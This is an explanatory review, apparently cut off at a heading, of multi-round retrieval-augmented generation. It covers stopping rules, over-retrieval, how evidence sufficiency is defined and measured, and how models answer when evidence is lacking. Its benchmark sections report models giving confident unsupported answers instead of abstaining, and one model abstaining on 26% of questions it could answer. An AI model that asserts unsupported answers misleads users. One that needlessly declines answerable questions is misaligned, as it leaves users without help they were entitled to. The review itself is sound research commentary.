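# Retrieval sufficiency and over-retrieval in multi-round retrieval-augmented generation

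## How multi-round retrieval works and where it can go wrong

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers questions by searching an outside source, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the web, and adding the passages it finds to a language model's input. The model still draws on what it learned in training, its *parametric knowledge*, but the passages can supply facts that it never learned or that have changed since. The simplest systems search once and then answer. Multi-round RAG allows several searches, and each query can depend on what the earlier ones found.

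A system that can search several times needs a way to decide when to stop. If it stops too soon, it answers without the facts it needs. If it goes on too long, it wastes time and computing power on searches that add nothing new, and it may retrieve text that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### A single search

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. A retriever turns the question *x* and each passage *z* into vectors (lists of numbers), q(x) and d(z), and scores the passage by the inner product d(z)·q(x). Training raises the scores of passages that help answer the question. The language model receives the question and the few highest-scoring passages (five or ten in their training runs). Older retrievers such as BM25, which scores passages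 by the words they share with the query, remain common.

Lewis and colleagues' model processed the question with one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities. Most later systems put all the top passages into one input. This input, called the *context*, contains the question and any earlier queries and retrieved passages.

On Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google, the best version of the 2020 system gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval, which was many times larger, scored 36.6%. The 2020 system still used knowledge stored in its parameters, and got 11.8% of questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

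One search often fails on a *multi-hop question*, whose answer requires combining two or more facts. An example is "In which city was the director of the 2019 film *Parasite* born?" The first hop leads from the film to its director, and the second from the director to a birthplace. A search using the question's words tends to find pages about the film, because the question doesn't include the director's name, the best clue to the second fact. The search might still find the director's biography, since it mentions the film.

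Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, give an example where one search is not enough. A search for the country where the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured finds the ride's Wikipedia page, which does not mention the country. The system first has to work out that Mack Rides built the ride, and then search for that company.

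### The multi-round loop

Most multi-round systems are variations on one loop:

```
context = question
repeat for at most T rounds:
    draft an answer, or judge whether the context supports one
    if the stopping policy accepts: return the answer
    write a query for what is still missing
    fetch the top k passages for that query
    append the query and the passages to the context
return the best available answer, or abstain
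```

A *round* here is one search plus the addition of its results to the context. The *stopping policy* is the rule that turns a judgment about the evidence into a decision to stop or continue searching. To *abstain* is to decline to give a definite answer.

Systems differ in which component decides whether to keep searching, and when. In *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model drafts an answer with its reasons in every round, and a separate small model then accepts the draft or sends the system back to search. In *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the answering model runs only after a judge has found the evidence adequate or the rounds have run out.

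The plain loop appends each round's results to the context, so whatever a poor query retrieves stays there for every later round. Some designs avoid this. Li and colleagues keep only selected sentences from each batch of documents, and *DRAGIN* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the old documents with the new ones.

### The *Parasite* question, round by round

The trace below is an invented example, but the facts about the films and directors are real. The question has the same structure as Li and colleagues' question about the director of *Home Alone*.

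| Searches so far | Latest query | What the new passage adds | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing | Seoul (wrong) |
| 1 | director of the 2019 film Parasite | Bong Joon Ho directed it | Seoul (wrong) |
| 2 | Bong Joon Ho birthplace | Bong was born in Daegu, South Korea | Daegu (right) |
| 3 | Parasite film director | Charles Band directed a 1982 American horror film called *Parasite* | Los Angeles (wrong) |

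After one search, the context contains an article about the 2019 film but not Bong's birthplace. A model could easily guess Seoul, because his family moved there when he was in elementary school. The film is also set there, so the article mentions Seoul several times, which can make the guess look better supported than it did before the search.

After the second search, the model has enough information to answer the question. The third search returns an accurate passage about the wrong film. The year shows that the passage is irrelevant, but a model that loses track of the year may switch to Charles Band, recall that he was born in Los Angeles, and give that as its answer. A passage that does not help answer the question is a *distractor*. This one is a *hard distractor* because it is on the same topic and easy to mistake for evidence.

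Answering after zero or one search is *premature answering*, because the system answers before it has a *sufficient context*, roughly one with enough information to support a definite answer. The third search is *over-retrieval*, searching when it cannot improve the answer. Yang and colleagues named the two failures "over-confidence" and "over-retrieval". Over-retrieval does not always lead to a wrong answer. If the third search had returned another biography of Bong, the answer would still have been Daegu, and the search would only have wasted time and computation.

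### Unnecessary and redundant searches

If the model already knew from training that Bong comes from Daegu, even the first two searches were avoidable. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides over-retrieval into two kinds. An *unnecessary search* is one the model makes when it could have answered from parametric knowledge, and a *redundant search* is one it makes after it has already found sufficient evidence. The third search in the table is redundant for any model, but whether the first is unnecessary depends on which model is answering.

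Which questions need a search can also change for one model over time. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions that a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between steps 100 and 300 of its training. A fixed list of questions that need a search would not have stayed correct for that model, let alone for others.

These definitions differ on whether a model's memory counts as evidence. Li and colleagues instruct their judge to consider only what is in the context, so a model that answers "Daegu" from memory before any search has answered prematurely. By Tang and colleagues' standard, the same model has behaved well, since it was right and avoided two searches. The stricter rule makes more sense when a user wants a source to check, or when the facts may have changed since training. The looser rule suits stable facts that the model reliably knows.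 But it can be hard to tell from the output whether a model is remembering or guessing, since it could write "Seoul" as confidently as "Daegu".

### The test questions and how researchers score them

Four sets of questions recur in this research. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, and Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HotpotQA* that a reader can answer most of them from a few neighbouring sentences. Their own set, HotpotQA, has about 113,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. A "bridge" usually links the two paragraphs, such as the name Thom Yorke for the question "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) created 2WikiMultiHopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They generated its 192,606 questions from templates and a database of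 facts, and some ask which of two films has the director who was born first. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) chains simpler questions into about 25,000 harder ones of two to four hops, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" (Belfast, then Northern Ireland, then the pound sterling).

A question that looks multi-hop does not always need every hop. If the supplied paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, a model can find the novel without first working out who the question is about. Trivedi and colleagues found HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA more open to such shortcuts than MuSiQue. To build MuSiQue, they hid the answer to one step and discarded the combination if a strong model could still answer the next. They also made a version that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which allows a fair test of abstention. Shorter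 chains are more common in MuSiQue. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable questions in the MuSiQue validation set have two hops, 760 have three and 405 have four.

Researchers usually report two scores. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after normalising case and punctuation. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and R the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then

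F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the reference "Daegu", the answer "Daegu, South Korea" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. It scores 0 on exact match and 0.5 on F1, although most people would call it correct. Neither score depends on how the model reached its answer, so "Daegu" gets full marks whether the model found it in a biography or guessed it. On an answerable question, abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer such as "Los Angeles".

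### From a fixed pattern to learned searching

IRCoT (Trivedi et al., 2022), an early and influential version of the loop, alternates reasoning and retrieval in a fixed pattern. It first retrieves paragraphs using the question. The model then writes one sentence of step-by-step reasoning, and the system uses that sentence as the next query and adds the new paragraphs to the collection. Retrieval ends when a sentence contains "answer is:" or after eight steps. The model then reads the collected paragraphs, at most fifteen, and answers.

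With GPT-3 as the model, IRCoT beat a single search by 7.1 F1 points on HotpotQA, 13.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.1 on MuSiQue. These large gains are the basic case for searching more than once. On a fourth dataset, IIRC, IRCoT's recall of relevant paragraphs was 21.2 points higher than a single search's, but its answers did not improve. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 already contained much of the relevant information, since it did about as well on IIRC without retrieval.

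IRCoT's stopping rule is also weak because it depends on a phrase and not on the evidence. If the model writes "answer is: Seoul" after the first search, retrieval ends, even if the retrieved text doesn't support that answer.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to issue their own searches using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. While reasoning, the model can write a search query between special markers. The software around it then pauses the text, runs the search, inserts the results and lets the model continue. This can repeat until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on its actions. Performance improved by 41% in relative terms for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 20% for one with 3 billion, compared with a range of earlier RAG methods under the same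 conditions.

The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference, so it penalized a needless search only if that search led to a wrong answer. The model's instructions also included the line "You can search as many times as you want."

*Search Wisely* (2025) compares the number of searches a model made with the number of hops in each question. Search-R1 made more searches than there were hops on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and on 40.8% of those in Bamboogle, a smaller multi-hop set. R1-Searcher, another model trained to search, made too few searches by this measure on 21.8% of MuSiQue questions and too many on 10.6%. It answered wrongly in about 87% of the cases with too few searches and 83% of those with too many, compared with 68% where the numbers matched.

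Those figures suggest that both failures are common in trained systems, but they do not show how much harm either one does, because hard questions probably cause both unusual numbers of searches and wrong answers. Counting hops is also a crude measure, since a system has good reason to search again after a badly worded first query, and a single search sometimes covers two hops.

### When is another search worth making?

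Su and colleagues point out that an extra search takes time and computation and may add irrelevant text that makes the answer worse. How much extra time, computation and risk is acceptable depends on the use. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats searching as excessive once the resources it uses grow out of proportion to the gain in correct answers, which can happen even while accuracy is still rising. On that view, someone chatting casually may prefer a quick reply, a doctor working on a diagnosis can justify a longer search, and legal research may call for a nearly exhaustive search.

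The system also has to decide whether another search is worth making before it sees the results. In the *Parasite* example, searching again after the first round is the only way to get the birthplace from a source. After the second round, another query might return a page that confirms Daegu or the one about Charles Band. In each round, the system can base its decision only on the context so far and what the model learned in training.

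## What it means for evidence to be sufficient, and how this is measured

Researchers use two standards for what counts as enough evidence. One depends only on the question and the retrieved text, and the other on whether a particular model can answer correctly given that text.

### A definition based on the text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given C. Most later work starts from this definition.

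An answer is "plausible" if it is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Joren and colleagues call a context insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialist knowledge that the context leaves out.

- **Multi-hop questions.** A reader may combine facts from the context but may not invent the links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not tell anyone where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
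- **Ambiguous questions.** The context has to separate the possible meanings and provide an answer. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context is sufficient if it mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball.
- **Ambiguous contexts.** If the text allows several answers, it must also contain a way to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

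The train example works only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France, so the definition allows some general knowledge. Joren and colleagues do not draw a sharp line between that and the specialist knowledge that the context must supply, and two careful people could therefore disagree about a borderline case.

### Relevance, entailment and truth

A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is closely related but insufficient, because it doesn't name the laboratory, as a passage placing room 404 at CERN would.

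Sufficiency also differs from *entailment*. An entailment check tests whether the context supports a particular answer, whereas a sufficient context only has to support some answer. A context that entails the reference answer is sufficient, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if two people share a name and the reference answer is about one of them, a retrieved page about the other may answer the question without entailing the reference answer.

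The supported answer doesn't have to be true, either. If the only biography in the context wrongly gave Bong Joon Ho's birthplace as Busan, the context would be sufficient for a false answer. Joren and colleagues allow this on purpose, because a deployed system has no reference answer to compare against and the reference answers in test sets are sometimes wrong. Even a perfect sufficiency check therefore doesn't protect against an inaccurate source.

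Adding evidence can also make a sufficient context insufficient. If the next search returned a biography with the correct birthplace, Daegu, the context would contain conflicting birthplaces and be insufficient until something showed which page to trust.

### Sufficiency for a particular model

Yang and colleagues use a different standard to train their *critic*, a separate model that accepts or rejects each draft. They count the evidence as sufficient if the answering model gives the correct answer when it has that evidence. They chose this standard because labels that people write without a particular model in mind may not match what the answering model still needs.

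Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, turn this into a matter of degree. If x is the question together with the evidence so far, they measure its sufficiency as

p\*(x) = the probability that an answer sampled from the model, given x, is correct.

They estimate p\* by sampling ten answers and counting the correct ones.

The table shows how both standards apply to the *Parasite* question. The middle columns follow the trace from the previous section, and the last column is for a hypothetical model that reliably remembers Bong's birthplace.

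| Searches so far | Is the text sufficient? | Is it enough for the model in the trace? | Is it enough for a model that knows the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no (Seoul) | yes (Daegu) |
| 1 | no | no (Seoul) | yes (Daegu) |
| 2 | yes | yes (Daegu) | yes (Daegu) |
| 3 | yes | no (Los Angeles) | yes (Daegu) |

The standards disagree before any search about the model that already knows the answer, because it can answer without retrieved evidence. After the third search, they disagree about the model in the trace, which misreads the evidence even though the context still contains both facts. A critic trained on the model's own successes should reject this answer, and in a simple loop the rejection triggers another search. Removing the misleading passage would probably help more, since no fact is missing.

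Like exact match, this standard gives credit for lucky guesses, and a guess on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. Sampling ten answers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The disagreement also appears in real data. Li, Shung and Stadie took three-hop questions from MuSiQue and showed models two of the three supporting paragraphs. The success rate was high only when the two included the paragraph for the last hop. Even those contexts lacked a link in the chain, so a strict reader would call them insufficient, but the models could often answer anyway.

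Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) defend the text-based standard in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. They argue that training a system on correct answers teaches it what its model remembers, regardless of the passages it is given. They tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model could remember. Four methods that judged the evidence by examining a generated answer ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence in 50% to 52% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Their own scorer, which reads only the question and passages, did so in 77% of pairs.

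That result is a good reason to distrust a model's untrained confidence in its own answer. It is weaker evidence against the model-based standard, because none of the four methods involved training to predict when the model would be right on this kind of evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie did train models to make that prediction. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the success of a different model, Kimi K2.6, at least as accurately as Kimi K2.6 predicted its own. A 4-billion-parameter version did much worse.

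### An automatic rater and its 115 test cases

To label large numbers of contexts, Joren and colleagues built an automatic rater by prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The prompt includes one worked example and instructs the model to list the questions it would need to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. The model then answers them step by step and labels the context sufficient or insufficient.

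The rater was tested on 115 question-context pairs from four existing question sets. Human experts had labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient without seeing the reference answers. Many of the insufficient contexts mentioned the right people or places. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Method | Needs the reference answer? | Accuracy | Correct out of 115 |
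|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | no | 93.0% | 107 |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | no | 87.8% | 101 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | no | 87.0% | 100 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | yes | 82.6% | 95 |
| Check whether the answer's words appear | yes | 80.9% | 93 |

The entailment model was right about 94% of the contexts it labeled sufficient, but it missed 27% of the contexts that were sufficient. This fits the argument above, because entailment of the reference answer is a stricter condition than sufficiency. Searching the context for the answer's words produced only two fewer correct labels.

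With only 115 cases, the numbers are imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for 107 correct runs from about 87% to 96%, so Rashtchian and Juan's description of the accuracy as "at least 93%" is too strong. The single worked example accounts for seven cases.

A larger worry is that the result may not carry over to harder questions. None of the 115 cases came from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, but Joren and colleagues used the rater on both. It labelled the evidence insufficient for 55.4% of their MuSiQue sample, although the dataset's creators had classed every question in that sample as answerable from the supplied paragraphs. Some of those paragraphs may not support the answers, but the rater may also have trouble following longer chains of facts.

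In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran the same rater prompt with GPT-4o on much larger sets. They removed supporting passages to create insufficient contexts, and left out questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory. The rater was 87.8% accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 84.0% on HotpotQA, but only 64.9% on MuSiQue and 59.5% on the version of MuSiQue with specially written unanswerable questions. The change of model may explain part of the drop, but these results give little reason to expect 93% accuracy on questions with three or four hops.

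Jain and Garimella also found that a model can label the same context differently from one run to the next. One context stated that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question was how much the band earned from the tour. The model labeled the context sufficient in one run, but insufficient in another because the figure might include other income. They therefore prompted a small model five times to identify what was missing, chose the most typical of the five claims, and used GPT-4o to check whether that information was absent. This raised accuracy to about 72% on both versions of MuSiQue.

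### Why passages have to be judged together

In the *Parasite* example, neither the article about the film nor Bong's biography is sufficient alone, but together they are. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, conclude that sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages, and that a system cannot determine it by scoring each passage separately and taking the highest or average score.

Suppose the system has drafted the answer "Daegu" and retrieved Bong's biography, but nothing that connects him to *Parasite*. The biography looks like strong support, so a rule that uses only the highest passage score accepts the answer even though one hop is missing. Averaging the scores can hide a contradiction. Suppose the draft answer is "Seoul" and one of five passages gives the birthplace as Daegu. If a checker assigns a contradiction probability of 0.95 to that passage and 0.02 to each of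 the others, the average is only about 0.21, even though that one passage is enough to refute the answer.

FLAMe, the smaller rater Joren and colleagues used, has a related weakness. It can't process a long context at once, so they split the text into pieces and counted the whole context as sufficient if any single piece was. If the two facts about *Parasite* fell into different pieces, this procedure would miss that they are sufficient together.

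SURE-RAG checks a drafted answer, so it is closer to an entailment check than to Joren and colleagues' definition. A small language model reads each passage with the question and the draft, and estimates the probability that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. A simple statistical model then combines these estimates and outputs one of three labels: supported, refuted or insufficient. It uses the strongest support and the strongest refutation, whether some passage covers each claim, how much the passages disagree, and how reliable the retrieval seems.

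Qiu and colleagues built a test of 4,026 examples from 900 HotpotQA questions, with five evidence conditions. The *Parasite* versions here are invented.

| Condition | Correct label | Evidence and drafted answer for *Parasite* |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | supported | Both facts and some distractors; "Daegu" |
| Partial evidence | insufficient | Only the director's name; "Daegu" |
| Hard-insufficient evidence | insufficient | Bong's career and awards; "Daegu" |
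| Irrelevant evidence | insufficient | Articles about unrelated films; "Daegu" |
| Natural refutation | refuted | Both facts; "Seoul" |

The scores here are *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels. F1 is computed here on labels instead of words, so P is the share of a system's uses of a label that are correct, and R is the share of that label's true cases that the system finds. Keeping the best passage score gave 0.59, averaging the passage scores gave 0.65, and SURE-RAG reached 0.90, or 0.91 after an adjustment to its probabilities. All three used the same passage checker, so the gain came from how SURE-RAG combined the estimates. Prompted GPT-4o scored 0.73 on a sample of 438 examples.

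A different model, which processed all the passages at once with no separate combining step, reached 0.89. This result supports the claim about sets more directly than SURE-RAG's does, because SURE-RAG processes one passage at a time and cannot follow a chain of reasoning from one passage to another.

### Shortcuts in artificial tests

Researchers usually create insufficient evidence by editing sufficient evidence, and a system can score well by spotting any clues the edits leave. When Qiu and colleagues first tried building their test from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, a baseline that looked only at length and another that only counted shared words both beat their model. They kept SciFact as a cautionary example and moved to HotpotQA, where counting shared words still scored 0.61, slightly better than using the highest passage score.

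SURE-RAG's own result depends partly on such a clue. Its inputs included retrieval scores that came from the way Qiu and colleagues constructed the examples. Without those scores, macro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.84. This is still far above the score from averaging, but below the 0.89 of the model that read all the passages together and was given only the question, answer and text.

SURE-RAG also did poorly on HaluBench, a benchmark that tests whether systems can detect answers that the source text does not support. Its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Longer answers and different labels may explain part of the reversal, but a system that can find gaps researchers created will not necessarily find natural ones.

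Chen and colleagues examined these clues systematically. Their example is the question "When was Parasite's director born?", with one passage that names Bong as the director and another that gives his birth year. A researcher could make the evidence insufficient by deleting the second passage, by replacing it with one about an award, or by keeping both passages and asking where he was born instead. Deletion shortens the context, the replacement passage may share fewer words with the question, and the wording of the new question may reveal that the evidence is insufficient.

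*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which a method ranks the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence. Guessing gives 0.5, and ties count as half. Simply counting passages scored 0.89 on the IIRC dataset. On pairs built from HotpotQA, checking how well each passage covered the question's important words scored 0.94. Word overlap scored 0.99 on SQuAD 2.0 when the unanswerable questions were about a different topic, but only 0.57 when people had written them to fit the passage. A high score therefore means little unless simple methods like these have been tried on the same test.

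### How well current models judge sufficiency

Chen and colleagues also ran Joren and colleagues' rater prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. Its pairwise accuracy averaged 0.78 over six datasets, ranging from 0.68 on NeoQA to 0.86 on new questions about Wikipedia. The rater answers only yes or no, and it gave both members of a pair the same label in 26% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. Most of the lost accuracy came from these ties, in which the model missed the difference between two similar contexts. The figures imply that it ranked fewer than one pair in ten the wrong way round.

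Their own scorer, RINSE, averaged 0.84 on the same pairs with much smaller models. It combines three checks: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages together are sufficient. RINSE's advantage nearly disappeared on evidence sets from two real retrievers, where it scored 0.81 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.80.

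A model's internal activity may contain more information about whether evidence is sufficient than its answers do. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) built 7,173 examples in which the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or conflicting, and replaced real names with invented ones so that memory would not help. For each of 16 language models, they trained a simple classifier on internal activity recorded just before the model answered. The classifiers identified which of the three cases applied with up to 91% accuracy. When prompted to refuse or report a conflict where appropriate, the models themselves mostly scored near 33%, the level of guessing.

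That gap is partly due to small models following instructions poorly, since many answered every question regardless. The best prompt did as well as the classifier, at 82%, with gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested.

Errors in these judgments often involve treating insufficient evidence as sufficient. Martirosyan (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Information Sufficiency?*, had GPT-4o-mini decide whether facts from a database, combined with its own knowledge, were enough to answer each of about 1,500 questions. It scored an F1 of about 0.65 and tended to overestimate sufficiency. A smaller model trained for the task scored only 0.70. Fact-checking systems have similar trouble. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in a recent competition scored above 0.1 on claims for which the evidence was lacking or conflicting.

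Some apparent errors are disagreements about how literally the text must answer the question. In one test case that Jain and Garimella discuss, the question is what teachers are at high risk for. The test's creators had deleted a sentence about occupational burnout and labelled the rest insufficient, but the remaining text still named occupational stress as a hazard. That seems a plausible answer under Joren and colleagues' definition. When Jain and Garimella instructed their checker to reject inferences, its accuracy on this test rose from 58% to 90%. But all the contexts in the test were meant to be insufficient, so any stricter checker would have scored higher.

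A yes-or-no label also works poorly when the evidence covers only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies cases in which a system should answer some parts of a question and abstain on others. It also describes a benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence on five levels, including one for partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

A system that searches in rounds usually has only partial evidence between its first search and its last. To measure how models judge such evidence, Li, Shung and Stadie recorded the probability that a model would choose to answer instead of seeking more information. Before special training, this probability rose with each supporting paragraph they added. On three-hop questions where each step depended on the one before, it reached 0.71 after two of the three paragraphs, although the model's answers were correct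 only 6% of the time. After the model was trained on many combinations of evidence for the same questions, the probability after two paragraphs fell to 0.16, and it rose only when the third was added.

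## What models do when the evidence is insufficient

When a system stops searching without the evidence it needs, the model has to abstain or answer anyway. Most models in the tests below answer too readily. How often those answers are right depends heavily on what the models learned in training.

### Results from 2024

Joren and colleagues built their rater to find out whether wrong answers come from poor evidence or from poor use of good evidence. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes many facts that change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Each context contained at most 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). FreshQA comes with web pages that people picked to support the answers, and the rater labelled 77.4% of those contexts sufficient. It labelled about 56% of the HotpotQA contexts insufficient, close to the 55.4% already mentioned for MuSiQue.

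Four models then answered the questions, and another model classified their responses as correct, abstained or wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with sufficient and then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
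| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Every model did better with sufficient context, but the three larger models still correctly answered 33% to 61% of the questions that lacked it (Joren and colleagues give the range as 35–62%). Otherwise, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, especially on multi-hop questions.

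These success rates probably overstate how well the models cope with insufficient evidence. On 52 questions whose contexts human experts had labelled insufficient, GPT-4o answered 23% correctly and 15% incorrectly, Gemini 1.5 Pro 10% and 40%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10% and 37%. Each model abstained on the rest, which was at least half of the questions. Joren and colleagues had chosen questions that depended on the context, so the models' memory helped less. The experts' labels were also more reliable than the automatic rater's labels for MuSiQue, some of which may have been wrong.

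Retrieval also made the models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, because retrieval supplies information the models need to answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without access to current information often has good reason to decline. The exact size of the drop is also uncertain, because Claude's 52% is hard to reconcile with the table, which implies that it answered between 51% and 64% of each whole dataset correctly.

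### How a model can be right without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues sorted the correct answers that models gave with insufficient context into eight categories, but didn't report how many fell into each. Three of the categories involve some luck. A model has about an even chance of guessing correctly on a yes-or-no question or a choice between two options, such as which of two bands has more members. If a question is ambiguous, the model may guess the intended meaning.

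In three other categories, the model uses parametric knowledge:

- **A missing link.** One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes this as a video game and says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but doesn't connect the two. A model can easily infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
- **A missing fact.** Another question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to remember the role.
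- **The whole answer.** Sometimes the model could have answered without any context.

The seventh category covers questions that need many steps, such as comparing lists of winners to count the cyclists who won three particular races in the same year. The eighth covers errors by the rater or by the model that marked the answers.

Joren and colleagues believe that what the models already knew explains most of their 35–62% accuracy on insufficient context. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with no retrieval. But after the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer without any context, the models still answered many others correctly on insufficient context. Incomplete evidence can therefore be useful, because it may supply the one fact that the model lacks.

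Abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient therefore loses many correct answers. By the figures above, GPT-4o answered about 71% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, and nearly half of those correct answers came from contexts the rater had labelled insufficient. A strict rule would have cut the correct answers to about 37% of all questions and prevented wrong answers on at most 21%. That could still be worthwhile in medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and an unsupported one may be of little use. For less strict uses, Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, as a later section describes.

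### What newer models do

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested newer models by deleting the evidence from the search index. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the articles that supported the answer and any other passage that contained it. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, as search engines normally do when they have nothing useful. The models could search up to eight times, but they could only answer correctly from memory.

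The first number in each cell is the percentage for Natural Questions, and the second is for HotpotQA.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0 / 0 | 94 / 97 | 5 / 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 / 12 | 79 / 84 | 4 / 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 / 41 | 70 / 55 | 6 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 / 41 | 51 / 49 | 15 / 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 / 2 | 35 / 48 | 35 / 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 / 2 | 53 / 50 | 42 / 41 |

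The remaining runs, including 29% of Sonnet 5.5's runs on Natural Questions, ended without an answer. The wrong-answer rates are upper bounds because the scoring required the reference answer's exact words and counted correct answers phrased differently as wrong.

The two most capable models almost never abstained, but they were right far more often than the others. Opus 5.5 scored 54% on Natural Questions with the evidence in place, and deleting all the evidence lowered its score by only about 12 points. Qwen3-8B fell from 32% to 4%. Models that memorised more in training have an advantage on well-known Wikipedia facts, and Opus 5.5 would probably do much worse on a company's private files.

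Chandradevan and colleagues also told the models to answer "unknown" if they had no supporting evidence. Opus 5.5 then abstained on 21% of the Natural Questions set, but almost all the extra abstentions replaced correct answers, which fell from 42% to 22%, while wrong answers fell only from 53% to 51%. Sonnet 5.5 did better. Its abstentions rose by about 11 points, while its wrong answers fell by five points and its correct answers by four. Telling a model to abstain can therefore reduce unsupported answers without making the remaining ones much more reliable.

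Other recent tests also show that models have trouble deciding when to abstain. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on texts altered to introduce flaws that should make a model decline to answer. When the context contained several documents, even leading models made the right decision less than half the time. Using larger models or longer reasoning did not help.

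*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports that eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, abstained only slightly more often when a wrong answer replaced the correct one. Abstention rose by 5 percentage points on average and by 11 at most. This task differs from judging retrieved passages, but it also requires noticing that something is missing. The differences between models were much larger, with abstention ranging from 0% to 63% even when the correct answer was present.

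A high abstention rate is not evidence of good judgment, because a model can also abstain when it has enough information to answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained on 26% of the questions it had enough information to answer, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When repeated searches find nothing useful

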